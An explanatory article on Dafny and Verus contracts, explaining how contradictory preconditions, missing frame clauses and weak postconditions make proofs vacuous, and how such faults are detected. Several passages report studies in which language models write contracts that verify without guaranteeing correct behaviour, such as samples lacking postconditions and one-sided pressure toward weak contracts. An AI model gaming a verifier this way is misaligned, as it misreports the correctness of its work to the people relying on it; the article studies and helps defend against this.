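# Contradictory preconditions, missing frame clauses and unproved termination in model-written Dafny and Verus contracts

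## What a contract says and what a verifier proves

A program verifier proves, without running a program, that the code meets a formal statement of what it should do, called a contract. The contract for one method or function has up to four parts. The precondition must hold when a caller invokes the method, and the postcondition must hold when the method returns. Frame clauses limit which parts of memory a method may change or a function may depend on. A termination measure is a value that decreases at every loop iteration or recursive call and cannot decrease forever, which shows that the program stops.

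A successful proof covers every input that the precondition allows, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026), a study of how tightly contracts constrain behaviour, describes how engineers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library in this way. But a proof guarantees only what the contract states. Omissions from contracts mattered less when specialists wrote them by hand and argued over them. Language models now write contracts too, often together with the code.

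### Dafny and Verus

Dafny is a programming language built for verification. It originated at Microsoft Research, and Amazon's automated reasoning group now supports it, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026). Dafny programs look much like those in other imperative languages, with loops, arrays and classes, but Dafny also has keywords for contracts: `requires` for a precondition, `ensures` for a postcondition, `modifies` and `reads` for frame clauses, and `decreases` for a termination measure. After the proof, the compiler removes the contracts and translates the remaining code into C#, Java, Go or another ordinary language.

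*Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023) adds contracts and proofs to Rust, a systems language that programmers already use and whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory. Verus sorts functions into three modes. Executable functions are normal Rust and compile to machine code. Specification functions are pure mathematical definitions used in contracts, and proof functions hold lemmas. Verus erases specification and proof functions before compilation.

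Both tools turn the program and its contract into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and rely on an SMT solver, normally Z3, to search for proofs. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula about integers, arrays and similar objects true. Leino's lecture notes on building such a verifier, *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, describe the process for Dafny. A translator first rewrites the program in Boogie, a small intermediate language made for verifiers. A second component then works backwards from the postcondition, statement by statement, to find the weakest condition on the starting state that guarantees it. For an assignment `x := E`, it replaces `x` with `E` in the condition. The method's precondition must imply the condition obtained when this process reaches the start of the method.

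The postcondition is only one source of obligations. Dafny's reference manual lists many others, including proofs that every divisor is nonzero, every array index is in range, every call satisfies the callee's precondition, and the frame clause permits every write to an object. By default, Dafny collects all the obligations from one method body into a single query.

Verus, for example, asks the Z3 solver for values that falsify the obligations. The answer "unsat" means that no such values exist, so the obligations hold. Z3 may instead return a candidate counterexample, stop without an answer, or run out of time. A program and its contract count as accepted when the verifier reports no errors. Rejection doesn't show that the program is wrong, because a correct program can fail when the solver lacks a hint it needs.

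### One method, two proofs

An exercise in Dafny's getting-started guide calls for a method that takes a non-empty integer array and returns the position of its largest element. One solution is:

```dafny
method FindMax(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
{
  i := 0;
  var j := 1;
  while j < a.Length
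    invariant 0 <= i < j <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < j ==> a[k] <= a[i]
  {
    if a[i] < a[j] { i := j; }
    j := j + 1;
  }
}
```

The three lines under the method's name are the contract. The array must have at least one element; the result must be a valid position; no element may exceed the one at that position. The `invariant` lines belong to the proof. They state facts that hold each time execution reaches the top of the loop, and Dafny needs them because it cannot tell in advance how often the loop will run. In Verus the same contract reads almost identically:

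```rust
fn find_max(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (i: usize)
    requires a.len() > 0,
    ensures
        i < a.len(),
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==> a[k] <= a[i as int],
```

Logicians write the claim that such a contract makes as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the code and Q the postcondition. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, a large evaluation of model-written Verus contracts, give the usual reading: for any input that satisfies P and on which C terminates, the output satisfies Q. If C(s, s′) means that running the code from state s can end in state s′, the obligation has this shape:

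P(s) ∧ C(s, s′) ⇒ Q(s, s′), for all states s and s′.

In words, P and the effect of C together imply Q. To prove the body of `FindMax`, the verifier assumes the precondition without proving it and derives the postcondition. The first step is to check that the first invariant holds at the start of the loop, where `i` is 0 and `j` is 1, so the invariant becomes 0 ≤ 0 < 1 ≤ `a.Length`. The precondition gives `a.Length` > 0, and no whole number is both greater than 0 and less than 1, so Z3 finds no counterexample. If somebody deletes the `requires` line, the empty array becomes a counterexample and Dafny reports an error.

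Somebody has to pay for it, and that is the caller. Each call to `FindMax` creates an obligation to prove that the array in question is non-empty. In exchange the caller's proof may assume the postcondition afterwards, and nothing else about the result:

```dafny
method Caller()
{
  var a := new int[] [7, 7];
  var i := FindMax(a);
  assert a[0] <= a[i];  // follows from the contract
  assert i == 0;        // true when the code runs, but Dafny rejects it
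}
```

The body of `FindMax` updates `i` only for a strictly larger element, so it returns 0 on this array. But the contract does not mention ties, and Dafny ignores the body of every method except the one it is checking. (It can still use the bodies of functions, which are pure expressions that may appear in contracts.) The caller's proof must therefore hold for every body that meets the contract. The guide illustrates this with an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative, which a body that always returns 0 would satisfy.

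*Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a chapter of the Verus guide, illustrates the same protocol with a function `octuple` that multiplies an 8-bit integer by eight. Verus first rejects the body because the result might overflow. After a precondition restricts the input to between −16 and 15, Verus accepts the body but rejects the call `octuple(20)`. It accepts the call `octuple(10)` but cannot prove that the result is 80 until the programmer adds a postcondition that specifies the result.

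This division of labour is called modular verification. It keeps each proof small and lets a programmer rewrite a body without redoing its callers' proofs. It also makes the contract the only link between the body and its callers, so a defect in the contract affects both.

### Who writes the contract

In the oldest arrangement, a person or a benchmark supplies the contract and the model has to satisfy it. *AxDafny* (2026) calls the task proof synthesis when the model writes only the proof (loop invariants, assertions and lemmas), and program synthesis when it writes the code as well. AutoVerus and VeruSAGE, two systems for Verus, generate and repair proofs for contracts they receive. As long as the model cannot edit the contract, the verifier normally rejects code that contains a mistake.

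Supplied contracts can be wrong too. Silva and colleagues retell a case from IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Its contract did not require the system to execute each request exactly once, although the code did so. When researchers disabled the part that removes duplicate requests, the program still verified. Wang and colleagues screened 762 reference contracts, the ones that benchmark tasks supply as correct. They reviewed the 61 most suspicious and labelled 36 of those as candidate defects. But a supplied contract is the same for every model tested on it, so one careful audit repairs it for all of them.

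In a newer arrangement, the model receives existing code and writes the contract for it, usually along with the proof. StarVerus, which coordinates several model agents, works this way for Verus. If the code has a bug and the model infers the intended behaviour from the code, the contract may specify the buggy behaviour, and the proof then confirms only that the code behaves as written.

The model may instead write the contract, code and proof, starting from a description in English. As *Djinnlang* (2026) remarks about systems of this kind, nothing forces the specification to be complete. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with the task of returning the maximum of a list. Its example contract uses a condition named `MaxCorrect`, which sounds right but holds for any result that is not negative, so a method that returns 0 for the list [5,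 3, 7] passes.

In the last two arrangements, an error in the contract can count as a success, because if {P} C {Q} holds, then {P′} C {Q′} also holds whenever P′ implies P and Q implies Q′. Any accepted contract therefore stays true of the code when somebody narrows its precondition or loosens its postcondition (the solver may fail to prove the new version, but no counterexample exists). Widening the precondition or tightening the postcondition makes the proof harder, and often impossible. The verifier therefore tends to reject contracts that guarantee more than the code delivers, but it accepts those that guarantee too little.

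Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this filter on 395 accepted programs whose contracts Verus had proved equivalent to the reference. They left the code unchanged and tried to alter the contracts in known directions. Verification failed for 729 of 845 attempts to weaken a precondition and 691 of 948 attempts to strengthen a postcondition. A model that keeps revising its contract until the verifier accepts it is under the same one-sided pressure, whether or not it aims for an easy contract. The pressure is presumably stronger when training also rewards acceptance.

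Silva and colleagues found a method in the benchmark VeriEquivBench that computes how many rungs must be added to a ladder. The benchmark had labelled the method's contract strong, but it guarantees only that the result is not negative. When they replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, Dafny accepted it. On one test input, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

They call a contract weak if it allows more than one output for some admissible input, and strong if it has at least one admissible input and allows exactly one output for each. By this measure, they certified the contracts of 3,323 of 3,910 benchmark methods as weak. A weak contract is not always wrong. The contract of `FindMax` is also weak, because it permits either position when two elements tie, but most callers would not mind.

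The extreme case is a contract with no postcondition. When the `ensures` clause is missing, Dafny supplies `ensures true`, which every result satisfies. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a published pipeline on the 164 problems of the HumanEval benchmark. In this pipeline, the model writes Dafny as an intermediate step towards Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples, and 94.7% of the accepted ones had no `ensures` clause in the generated implementation. Much of this probably comes from the prompt, whose worked example also lacks one. Still, 92.6% of the samples passed the benchmark's basic tests. Dafny's acceptance established only that the programs stop and do not crash under the assumptions in the file, not that they solve the problems.

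When models do write postconditions, the results are better but still mixed. Wang and colleagues collected 7,081 accepted Verus programs from four workflows and five models. They checked each contract for triviality, ran it against concrete inputs and outputs, and compared it with the reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. The rest are not necessarily defective, since 55.0% of them were flagged only because an attempt to prove the two contracts equivalent failed, which can happen even when the contracts agree. Still, an evaluation that counts every accepted program as a success includes many that nobody has shown to be successful.

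Most of the contracts described so far have a fault visible in the postcondition. Three other gaps are harder to see because the postcondition can be exactly what the programmer wanted. All three can be explained using the obligation P(s) ∧ C(s, s′) ⇒ Q(s, s′). A contradictory precondition makes P false for every input, so the implication holds whatever Q is. A missing frame condition leaves part of the final state s′ unconstrained by Q and the frame clauses, so the code can change that part without breaking the proof. Unproved termination matters because C(s, s′) relates a starting state only to final states that the program actually reaches, so a run that never stops has no final state to check against Q.

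## How a contradictory precondition makes every postcondition provable

A precondition is contradictory when no input satisfies it. The obligation P(s) ∧ C(s, s′) ⇒ Q(s, s′) then holds for any code and any postcondition:

1. P(s) is false for every starting state s.
2. So P(s) ∧ C(s, s′) is false for every s and s′, whatever the code C does.
3. An implication with a false left-hand side is true. So the obligation is true for every s and s′, whatever Q is.

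Q can even be the constant `false`, which no final state satisfies. Step 3 follows from the ordinary meaning of "every". The sentence "every element of this array is positive" is true of an empty array because the array contains no counterexample. Z3 likewise finds no counterexample, because one would need a state that satisfies P and no such state exists. The verifier then reports no errors, just as it does after an informative proof. A proof that succeeds because its assumptions contradict each other is called a vacuous proof.

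A contradictory precondition also makes the other checks in the body provable. Dafny's guide to verification performance lists each `requires` clause among the facts available to the solver throughout the body, so the solver can use the contradiction to prove every array-bounds, zero-divisor and termination check there. Dafny separately checks that the contract's own clauses are well-formed, meaning that they cannot divide by zero or read outside an array. But according to Dafny's reference manual, it assumes the precondition when it checks the postcondition for these errors, so even a postcondition that reads `a[-1]` can pass. None of these checks tests whether any input satisfies the precondition.

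In an example from the Verus guide, Verus accepts the assertion `2 + 2 == 5` after `assume(false)`, which tells the solver to accept `false` without proof. A contradictory precondition has the same logical effect as `assume(false)` on the first line of the body, but it is harder to spot. A text search finds every `assume`, and according to the Dafny manual, the final compilation steps do not accept `assume false`. A contradictory `requires` clause looks like any other and compiles normally.

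### A binary search that admits no array

Binary search finds a key in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where the key could be. Suppose a model writes this version for arrays in strictly increasing order:

```dafny
method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < a.Length && 0 <= j < a.Length
                          ==> a[i] < a[j]
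  ensures r >= 0 ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != key
{
  r := -1;
}
```

The postcondition is correct, but the body doesn't search for the key. The postcondition requires a result of zero or more to be a position that holds the key, and a negative result to mean that the key is absent.

The mistake is in the second `requires` clause, which should compare each element only with later ones. As written, it covers every pair of positions in range, including a position paired with itself. The first clause requires the array to be non-empty, so position 0 exists. Taking i = j = 0 then gives `a[0] < a[0]`, which is false for every integer, so no array satisfies both clauses.

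To check the last postcondition, Z3 assumes that the body has returned −1 even though some position k holds the key. This assumption introduces the term `a[k]`, which lets Z3 substitute k for both i and j in the ordering clause and get `a[k] < a[k]`. That is a contradiction, so the counterexample is impossible and the postcondition is proved.

This step depends on a suitable term being present. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) explain that a solver often substitutes values into a "for all" formula only when an expression of a matching shape already occurs in the problem. If the postcondition of `BinarySearch` were simply `ensures false`, no array element would occur in the goal or the body, and Z3 might never try i = j = 0. Reading an element into a variable, as in `var first := a[0];`, would normally supply the missing term. The three-step derivation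 shows that the obligation is true, but the solver still has to find the contradiction. Some contradictory contracts therefore fail to verify only because such a term is missing.

The correct clause uses the range `0 <= i < j < a.Length`. The ladder method from VeriEquivBench uses the same range to order its array of rungs. With this range, Dafny rejects the body above, because the precondition now allows the array [3] with key 3, for which −1 is the wrong result.

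Deleting `a.Length > 0` instead removes the contradiction but leaves the method nearly as useless as before, since only an empty array satisfies the remaining precondition. It satisfies the faulty ordering clause because it has no positions to compare. Dafny could no longer prove `ensures false`, since the empty array would be a counterexample. The body that always returns −1 still verifies, this time for the sound reason that no key occurs in an empty array.

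### How contradictions arise

The simplest case is a clash between two clauses that each look sensible. Programmers have two conventions for the end of a range, and this contract mixes them:

```dafny
method SumRange(a: array<int>, lo: int, hi: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= lo <= hi < a.Length  // hi is the last position
  requires hi == a.Length            // hi is one past the last position
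```

Inside the body, Dafny assumes all the `requires` clauses together, so `hi` must be both less than and equal to the array's length. Verus treats a list of clauses the same way.

A contradiction can also sit inside a helper predicate, a named condition that contracts refer to:

```dafny
predicate StrictlyIncreasing(s: seq<int>)
{
  |s| > 0 &&
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |s| && 0 <= j < |s| ==> s[i] < s[j]
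}
```

Someone who reads only the clause `requires StrictlyIncreasing(s)` in a method's contract can't see whether the predicate's definition is contradictory. Such a contradiction can also affect many methods, because they often share one predicate. The Dafny manual describes a standard idiom in which a predicate `Valid()` defines when an object is properly formed, and the methods of its class mention it in their preconditions and postconditions. If `Valid()` is contradictory, no input satisfies the precondition of any method that requires it. A constructor usually exposes the mistake, because it has to establish `Valid()` for a new object and cannot.

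In Verus, a contradictory precondition may not help prove the postcondition, because a programmer can mark a specification function `closed`, which hides its body from other modules. If a function in another module has a precondition that calls a contradictory closed predicate, Z3 cannot use the contradiction and has to prove the postcondition as though the predicate could be true, even though no call can satisfy the precondition.

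A single clause can also conflict with the type of a parameter. The Verus guide explains that a `u8`, an unsigned 8-bit integer, carries a built-in constraint: its value is at least 0 and less than 256. Verus assumes this in the body without any `requires` clause. Somebody who adapts code from a language with unbounded integers might write:

```rust
fn frost_warning(temp: u8) -> (warn: bool)
    requires temp < 0,
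    ensures warn,
{
    false
}
```

If a precondition requires a `u8` to be below zero, Verus can prove `false` from it, because no `u8` is negative. Dafny has the same hazard with subset types, which restrict an existing type by a condition. One example in the manual is `type byte = x | 0 <= x < 256`, and no `byte` parameter `b` can satisfy `requires b == 256`. When a programmer declares a non-empty subset type, Dafny has to prove that a specific value, called a witness, satisfies the type's condition, but it doesn't require a witness for a precondition.

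Out-of-range indexing in Verus contracts is a subtler source of trouble. Here somebody has tried to express strict ordering by comparing neighbours:

```rust
fn largest(v: &Vec<u8>) -> (m: u8)
    requires
        v.len() > 0,
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < v.len() ==> v[i] < v[i + 1],
```

When `i` is the last position, the clause compares the last element with one beyond the end. In Dafny, the equivalent clause fails the well-formedness check. In Verus, an index expression in a contract is a mathematical function with a value for every integer, and the guide calls the value for an out-of-range index "meaningless and arbitrary". The function's definition recommends an index within bounds, but Verus does not enforce recommendations and normally checks them only after another part of a proof has failed, to help the programmer find the cause.

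No caller can ever establish the precondition of `largest`, because nothing is known about the arbitrary value beyond the end. But the precondition is not contradictory in the sense of the derivation above. The arbitrary value might exceed the last element, so Z3 cannot derive `false` from the clause, and the body still needs a real proof. If the contract also required the last element to be 255, the precondition would be contradictory, because the arbitrary value would have to be a `u8` greater than 255.

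### Why callers expose the mistake

The body of a method assumes the precondition, whereas a verified caller has to prove it. The shortest test of `BinarySearch` is therefore a call with a specific array:

```dafny
method Main()
{
  var a := new int[] [1, 3, 5];
  var r := BinarySearch(a, 3);  // Dafny rejects this call
}
```

Dafny reports an error at the call because it would have to prove `1 < 1`. The same happens with every other array.

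A caller can hide the problem by copying the faulty clauses into its own contract. The call then verifies because the caller assumes what it has to prove, but the next caller has to prove the same contradictory clauses. This is an easy mistake for a person or a model to make, because adding a missing assumption is a natural reaction to a failed precondition. The workaround fails at the first code that builds an actual array without contradictory assumptions of its own.

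Inheritance can also expose a contradictory precondition. When a Dafny class overrides a method inherited from a trait (a shared interface), Dafny must prove that the trait's precondition implies the new one. If the trait's precondition is satisfiable, it cannot imply a contradictory one, so the check fails.

Benchmark programs often lack this safeguard. Silva and colleagues note that each file in Dafny-Synthesis, one of the two benchmarks they study, contains a single method. Wang and colleagues' Verus tasks are also self-contained, each built around one target function. If a model writes a contract for such a method but no code that calls it, an ordinary run of the verifier has no call to check.

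Programmers often compile a verified component and call it from ordinary Rust, Java or C# code. The Verus chapter *Calling verified code from unverified code* states that Verus cannot check the `requires` clauses at such calls, so the developer is responsible for them. The compiled program does not check them either. An unverified program could pass [1, 3, 5] and the key 3 to a compiled `BinarySearch` and receive −1, with no warning that the proof did not cover this input. If the precondition is contradictory, the proof covers no run at all. The same chapter warns that a call which breaks the contract may also break memory safety.

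Run-time checks would reveal the error quickly. To find out whether generated inputs were admissible, Silva and colleagues compiled their Dafny methods with an option that raises an exception whenever a precondition fails. In their certificates, they also wrote preconditions as `expect` statements, which Dafny evaluates at run time. Either check would stop the first call to `BinarySearch` with an error. However, the compiler cannot turn every precondition into executable code, and Silva and colleagues excluded methods for which it could not.

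The Verus documentation recommends no precondition for functions that outside code can call. Instead, a public wrapper tests the condition and calls the internal function if the test passes, or returns an empty result if it fails. Verus still proves that passing the test satisfies the internal function's precondition. If that precondition is contradictory, any test Verus accepts must fail for every input, so the wrapper always returns the empty result, which a single ordinary unit test would show.

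In *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code*, Cok and Leino propose building such a test into the contract language. Their `recommends` clause, which differs from the Verus feature of the same name, requires verified callers to prove a condition but does not let the body assume it. If the condition is false on entry, the body must throw an exception and leave the existing state unchanged. Under this rule, a method with a contradictory condition would have to throw an exception on every call, and the verifier would reject a body that returns −1. The drawback is that the programmer has to write a test that Dafny could otherwise have shown to be unnecessary.

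Cok and Leino also describe a partial form of the same problem. Many methods begin by checking their parameters and throwing an exception if a value is unsuitable. If an ordinary `requires` clause already excludes the unsuitable values, the verifier treats the error-handling branch as unreachable, and any code in that branch passes verification, even if the precondition as a whole is satisfiable. But an unverified caller can still reach the branch, and tests are less likely to have exercised it.

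### When a false precondition is useful

Dafny and Verus could simply reject every precondition that they can prove contradictory. One reason not to is that programmers use false preconditions to show that a branch can never run:

```dafny
method Impossible() returns (r: int)
  requires false
{
  r := 0;
}

method Sign(n: int) returns (r: int)
  requires n != 0
{
  if n > 0 { r := 1; }
  else if n < 0 { r := -1; }
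  else { r := Impossible(); }
}
```

Dafny has to prove `false` at the call to `Impossible`. It can because the last branch runs only if n is 0, which the precondition of `Sign` excludes. The body of `Impossible` verifies vacuously, but the proof at the call shows that the last branch is unreachable. If somebody later removes `n != 0`, the call fails to verify.

Mathematical proofs by contradiction rely on the same rule. To show that a statement is true, the prover assumes its negation and derives `false`. A Dafny lemma that requires a condition and ensures `false` is a theorem that nothing satisfies the condition. Such a lemma, with the two `requires` clauses of `BinarySearch` as its precondition, would correctly and usefully diagnose the mistake. The form of a contract therefore doesn't show whether a contradiction is an error.

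Contradictory assumptions also turn up in well-maintained code. Tomb and Joshi examined four Dafny projects, including Dafny's standard library, and found intentional proofs by contradiction in three. Three of the projects also had constant subexpressions in their specifications or proof branches for cases that could not occur. Dafny also generates some assertions at points that no execution can reach. Its warning about contradictory assumptions is off by default, and programmers can use an annotation to silence it where the contradiction is deliberate.

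In other cases, whether a precondition is contradictory depends on values in the surrounding code. The Dafny manual suggests writing `seq(size, i requires 0 <= i < size => P)` to build a sequence from an anonymous function that computes the element at position `i`. When `size` is 0, no `i` satisfies the function's precondition, which is correct because an empty sequence has no elements to compute. A rule that every precondition must admit some input would reject this code or force the programmer to treat empty sequences separately.

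Any such rule would also have limits, because a precondition can contain quantifiers and, according to Dafny's performance guide, no algorithm can decide the validity of every formula with quantifiers. A verifier can reject the contradictions it can prove, or require a witness from the programmer, as Dafny does for non-empty subset types. Either approach would be reasonable for ordinary executable methods, where a contradictory precondition is almost always a mistake. Other tools may treat such preconditions differently. *Refute* (2017), an example file for VerCors, a verifier of Java and other languages, has a method with the precondition `1==0`, and the file's header gives "Fail" as the expected verdict.

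### Preconditions that are too narrow or too permissive

A contradictory precondition is the limiting case of a narrow one. Small changes to the binary search contract produce very different sets of admissible arrays:

| Condition on the array | Arrays admitted |
|---|---|
| `a.Length > 0`, and `a[i] < a[j]` for all i and j | none |
| `a[i] < a[j]` for all i and j | only the empty array |
| `a[i] <= a[j]` for all i and j | arrays whose elements are all equal, and the empty array |
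| `a[i] < a[j]` whenever i < j | arrays in strictly increasing order |
| `a[i] <= a[j]` whenever i < j | sorted arrays, with or without repeats |
| no condition | all arrays |

Only the first row is a contradiction. The third also omits `i < j`, but uses `<=` instead of `<`. Swapping `i` and `j` gives both `a[i] <= a[j]` and `a[j] <= a[i]`, so all elements must be equal. Such arrays exist, so a test for contradictions doesn't flag this row. But if the array is non-empty, a search that looks only at the first element satisfies the full postcondition.

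Whether a precondition is too narrow depends on what the method is for, so nobody can tell from the contract alone. Wang and colleagues compare the generated precondition P with a reference precondition P₀. If P₀ ⇒ P fails, P excludes an input that the reference admits and is too narrow relative to it. If P ⇒ P₀ fails, P admits an input that the reference excludes and is too permissive. Both can fail at once. A contradictory P always satisfies P ⇒ P₀, since `false` implies every P₀, but it fails P₀ ⇒ P unless the reference is contradictory too. Checking only P ⇒ P₀ would therefore accept a precondition that excludes every input.

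A precondition can also be stricter than the proof needs. Tomb and Joshi give a binary search that requires a sorted array but has no postcondition. Dafny only has to prove that the code stays within the array and terminates, and neither depends on the order of the elements. A caller still needs a sorted array to get the right answer, so the better repair here is to keep the precondition and add the missing postcondition, whose proof would use it.

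An overly permissive precondition is usually less dangerous, because widening a precondition makes the proof harder. For instance, Dafny cannot prove that a negative result from a binary search means the key is absent if the contract doesn't require the array to be sorted. If the verifier accepts the body, the code meets its postcondition on the extra inputs as well. The contract may still misdescribe the task, and tests can miss the error. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, deleting the clause `N>0` admitted inputs with N = 0, but every invalid input in the test suite also broke another clause, such as one that fixed the array's length at N. The remaining clauses still rejected all of these inputs, so the suite did not detect the deletion.

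A contradictory postcondition has a different effect. If some input satisfies the precondition but no result can satisfy the postcondition for that input, no terminating body can meet the contract, and the verifier rejects any attempt. The exception is a trusted function, whose body the verifier doesn't check. The verifier assumes the impossible postcondition wherever the function is called, which can make the caller's own proof vacuous.

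## How contradictory preconditions are found, and how often models write them

An ordinary run of Dafny or Verus does not flag contradictory preconditions, so finding them requires a separate check. The check can either prove that no input satisfies the precondition or find an input that does.

### Proving false from the precondition

The direct method states the contradiction as a theorem. Wang and colleagues do this for every contract they evaluate. Their obligation T1 is P ≡ false, where P is the generated precondition, and they write it as a Verus proof function so that quantifiers and helper functions keep their exact meaning. For the range contract that mixes two conventions for `hi`, T1 looks roughly like this:

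```rust
proof fn precondition_is_false(lo: int, hi: int, len: int)
    requires
        0 <= lo <= hi < len,
        hi == len,
    ensures
        false,
{
}
```

The body is empty because Z3 needs no proof hints here. If Verus accepts the function, no input satisfies the precondition. The check doesn't use the method's own code.

Wang and colleagues record one of three outcomes for each attempt. T1 is "proved" if Verus accepts it, "rejected" if the attempt finishes without a proof, and "unresolved" if the attempt does not finish, for instance because it exceeds the 20-second limit. They retry unresolved attempts with more time and resources. Only a "proved" result gives definite information about the precondition.

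Silva and colleagues call a contract vacuous if no input satisfies its precondition, and they need to detect such contracts for a different reason. To certify that a contract allows only one output per input, they generate a method that calls the original twice on equal inputs. Dafny must then prove from the contract alone that the two results agree. In simplified form:

```dafny
method Check(x1: seq<int>, x2: seq<int>) returns (r1: int, r2: int)
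  requires Pre(x1) && Pre(x2) && x1 == x2
  ensures r1 == r2
{
  r1 := M(x1);
  r2 := M(x2);
  assert false;  // added for the vacuity check; Dafny should reject it
}
```

If `Pre` is contradictory, Dafny can prove `r1 == r2` whatever the postconditions of `M` are, so a contract that admits no input would receive a certificate of strength. The validator therefore runs a check, V5, which appends `assert false` and verifies the method again. If Dafny proves the added line, the validator rejects the certificate.

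Tomb and Joshi describe a broader version of this check, called smoke testing, that several verifiers automate. The verifier inserts `assert false` at many points in a program and reports each one it can prove. A provable `assert false` means that no execution reaches that point under the current assumptions. The cause may be a contradictory precondition or a harmless dead branch. On one industrial Dafny project, smoke testing produced 2,897 warnings, which Tomb and Joshi considered too many for developers to sort through.

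### A contradiction in a trusted function

A contradiction can also come from a promise that the verifier assumes without proof. Tomb and Joshi illustrate this with a search function that has a contract but no body yet. The annotation `{:axiom}` marks it as trusted:

```dafny
function {:axiom} Find(s: seq<int>, x: int, beg: int, end: int): (i: int)
  requires 0 <= beg < |s| && 0 <= end < |s|
  ensures beg < i < end
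  ensures s[i] == x

method CallFind()
{
  var s := [42, 43];
  var i := Find(s, 47, 0, 1);
  assert s[i] == 45;  // false, but Dafny accepts it
}
```

The call satisfies the precondition, since 0 and 1 are valid positions in a sequence of length two. Dafny then assumes the postcondition `beg < i < end`, which becomes 0 < i < 1. No integer lies strictly between 0 and 1, so Dafny can use the contradiction to prove any claim after the call, including that the sequence contains 45.

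T1 would not catch this mistake, because many inputs satisfy the precondition of `Find`. The postcondition can also be satisfied when, for example, `beg` is 0 and `end` is 5, so the problem appears only when a caller supplies particular arguments. The example has a second fault, which is that `Find` guarantees it will locate `x` whether or not the sequence contains it, and 47 is not in the sequence.

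Dafny can warn about contradictory preconditions by using the unsatisfiable core that Z3 can return with a proof. Z3 proves a goal by showing that the assumptions and the negated goal cannot all be true. The core is a subset of these formulas that is already contradictory. In an informative proof, the core includes the negated goal. If it contains only assumptions, they contradict each other and the proof does not depend on the goal.

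Tomb and Joshi label each assumption and goal, read the labels in the core and map them back to locations in the Dafny source. For `CallFind`, Dafny reports both the assertion and the hidden check that the index `i` is in range as "proved using contradictory assumptions". The flag `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, added in Dafny 4.4, turns this warning on. It can also expose a contradictory precondition when Dafny checks the method's body, if the body or postcondition gives Dafny something to prove.

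Dafny's warning about contradictory assumptions can miss cases because Z3 is not guaranteed to return the smallest possible unsatisfiable core. The core may include the negated goal even when the assumptions alone are contradictory, and Dafny then treats the proof as depending on the goal and gives no warning.

It also makes verification slower and less stable. Across the four projects that Tomb and Joshi measured, the mean time per query rose by 20% to 73%, although the median hardly changed. A few hard queries account for most of the extra time. Failed proofs rose from 6 to 28 out of about 22,800 goals. For a project that runs the verifier on every change, these failures may be more of a nuisance than the delay.

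The most serious mistake the warning exposed was in Dafny itself. Dafny adds background axioms to every proof, and the axioms about newly allocated objects were inconsistent. They caused 69 of the 301 warnings in one project, and the developers have since fixed the axioms. Checking only the precondition would identify the wrong cause in such a case, because the contradiction comes from the verifier's axioms.

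### What a failed proof leaves open

If a verifier with consistent axioms proves `false` from a precondition, the matter is settled. If it fails, the precondition may be satisfiable, or the solver may have missed the contradiction. The faulty ordering clause from the binary search example shows how a contradiction can escape:

```dafny
lemma NoSuchArray(s: seq<int>)
  requires |s| > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |s| && 0 <= j < |s| ==> s[i] < s[j]
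  ensures false
{
  assert s[0] < s[0];
}
```

The assertion supplies the term `s[0]`, which leads Z3 to substitute 0 for both i and j. Without the assertion, Z3 might miss the contradiction, and Dafny would report that it could not prove `false`, just as it would for a sound precondition. More time may not help, because nothing else triggers that substitution.

The same weakness affects T1, which tests the contract without the code whose expressions might supply the missing term. V5 gives the verifier slightly more information, because the two calls also bring in the postconditions. But Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a failure to prove `false` does not rule out vacuity. They therefore assume without proof that the preconditions of the contracts they certify as strong are satisfiable.

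Failed proofs are poor evidence in other settings too. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested model-written contracts for 189 tasks in Lean, where people or models usually write proofs out explicitly. Two language models tried to prove that each contract agreed with the reference. For contracts written by OpenAI's o4-mini, neither prover succeeded on more than 3.7%, whereas 51.0% passed the tests. Ye and colleagues inspected 20 cases in which the proof failed but the tests passed, and the tests were right in all 20. Z3 is much better at routine proof obligations than those models were at Lean proofs, so the gap is probably smaller in Verus.

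### Producing an input

A precondition is not contradictory if at least one concrete input satisfies it. The array [1, 3, 5] satisfies the corrected clause, which compares `a[i]` and `a[j]` only when i < j. A program can check this by evaluating the precondition on that array, or the verifier can prove it.

Silva and colleagues use the first method. Each of their 3,323 certificates of weakness includes an input that passed a run-time check of the precondition, so none of those contracts is vacuous. Their 587 certificates of strength contain no such input. But their generator found at least one admissible input for 3,771 of the 3,910 methods in the dataset, so at least 448 of the 587 strong contracts are also satisfiable, and satisfiability has to be assumed for at most 139.

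Random inputs rarely satisfy a restrictive precondition, such as one that requires a strictly increasing array of positive integers. The generator therefore looks for common patterns in the precondition, such as bounds and sortedness, and builds inputs to match. Without this guidance, it found inputs for only 3,432 methods. Even with guidance, it found no admissible input for 107 methods that turned out to have one. A failed search is therefore no more conclusive than a failed proof, and both can fail on the same precondition.

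The best inputs for testing a generated precondition come from the task rather than from the contract under test. Wang and colleagues take inputs that the reference precondition admits and require the generated precondition to admit them too. A contradictory precondition rejects all of them. These inputs also expose many preconditions that are satisfiable but too narrow. When they deliberately tightened 394 preconditions that had matched the reference, their inputs exposed 391 of the changes. An input drawn from the generated contract is less useful because it shows only that the precondition is satisfiable. For example, a precondition can admit the empty array but exclude every array a user would want to search.

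Their cases with wrong outputs have a similar safeguard. A contract passes such a case only if it admits the input and rejects the output. Without the first condition, a contract with a contradictory precondition could pass every one of these cases because it admits no inputs.

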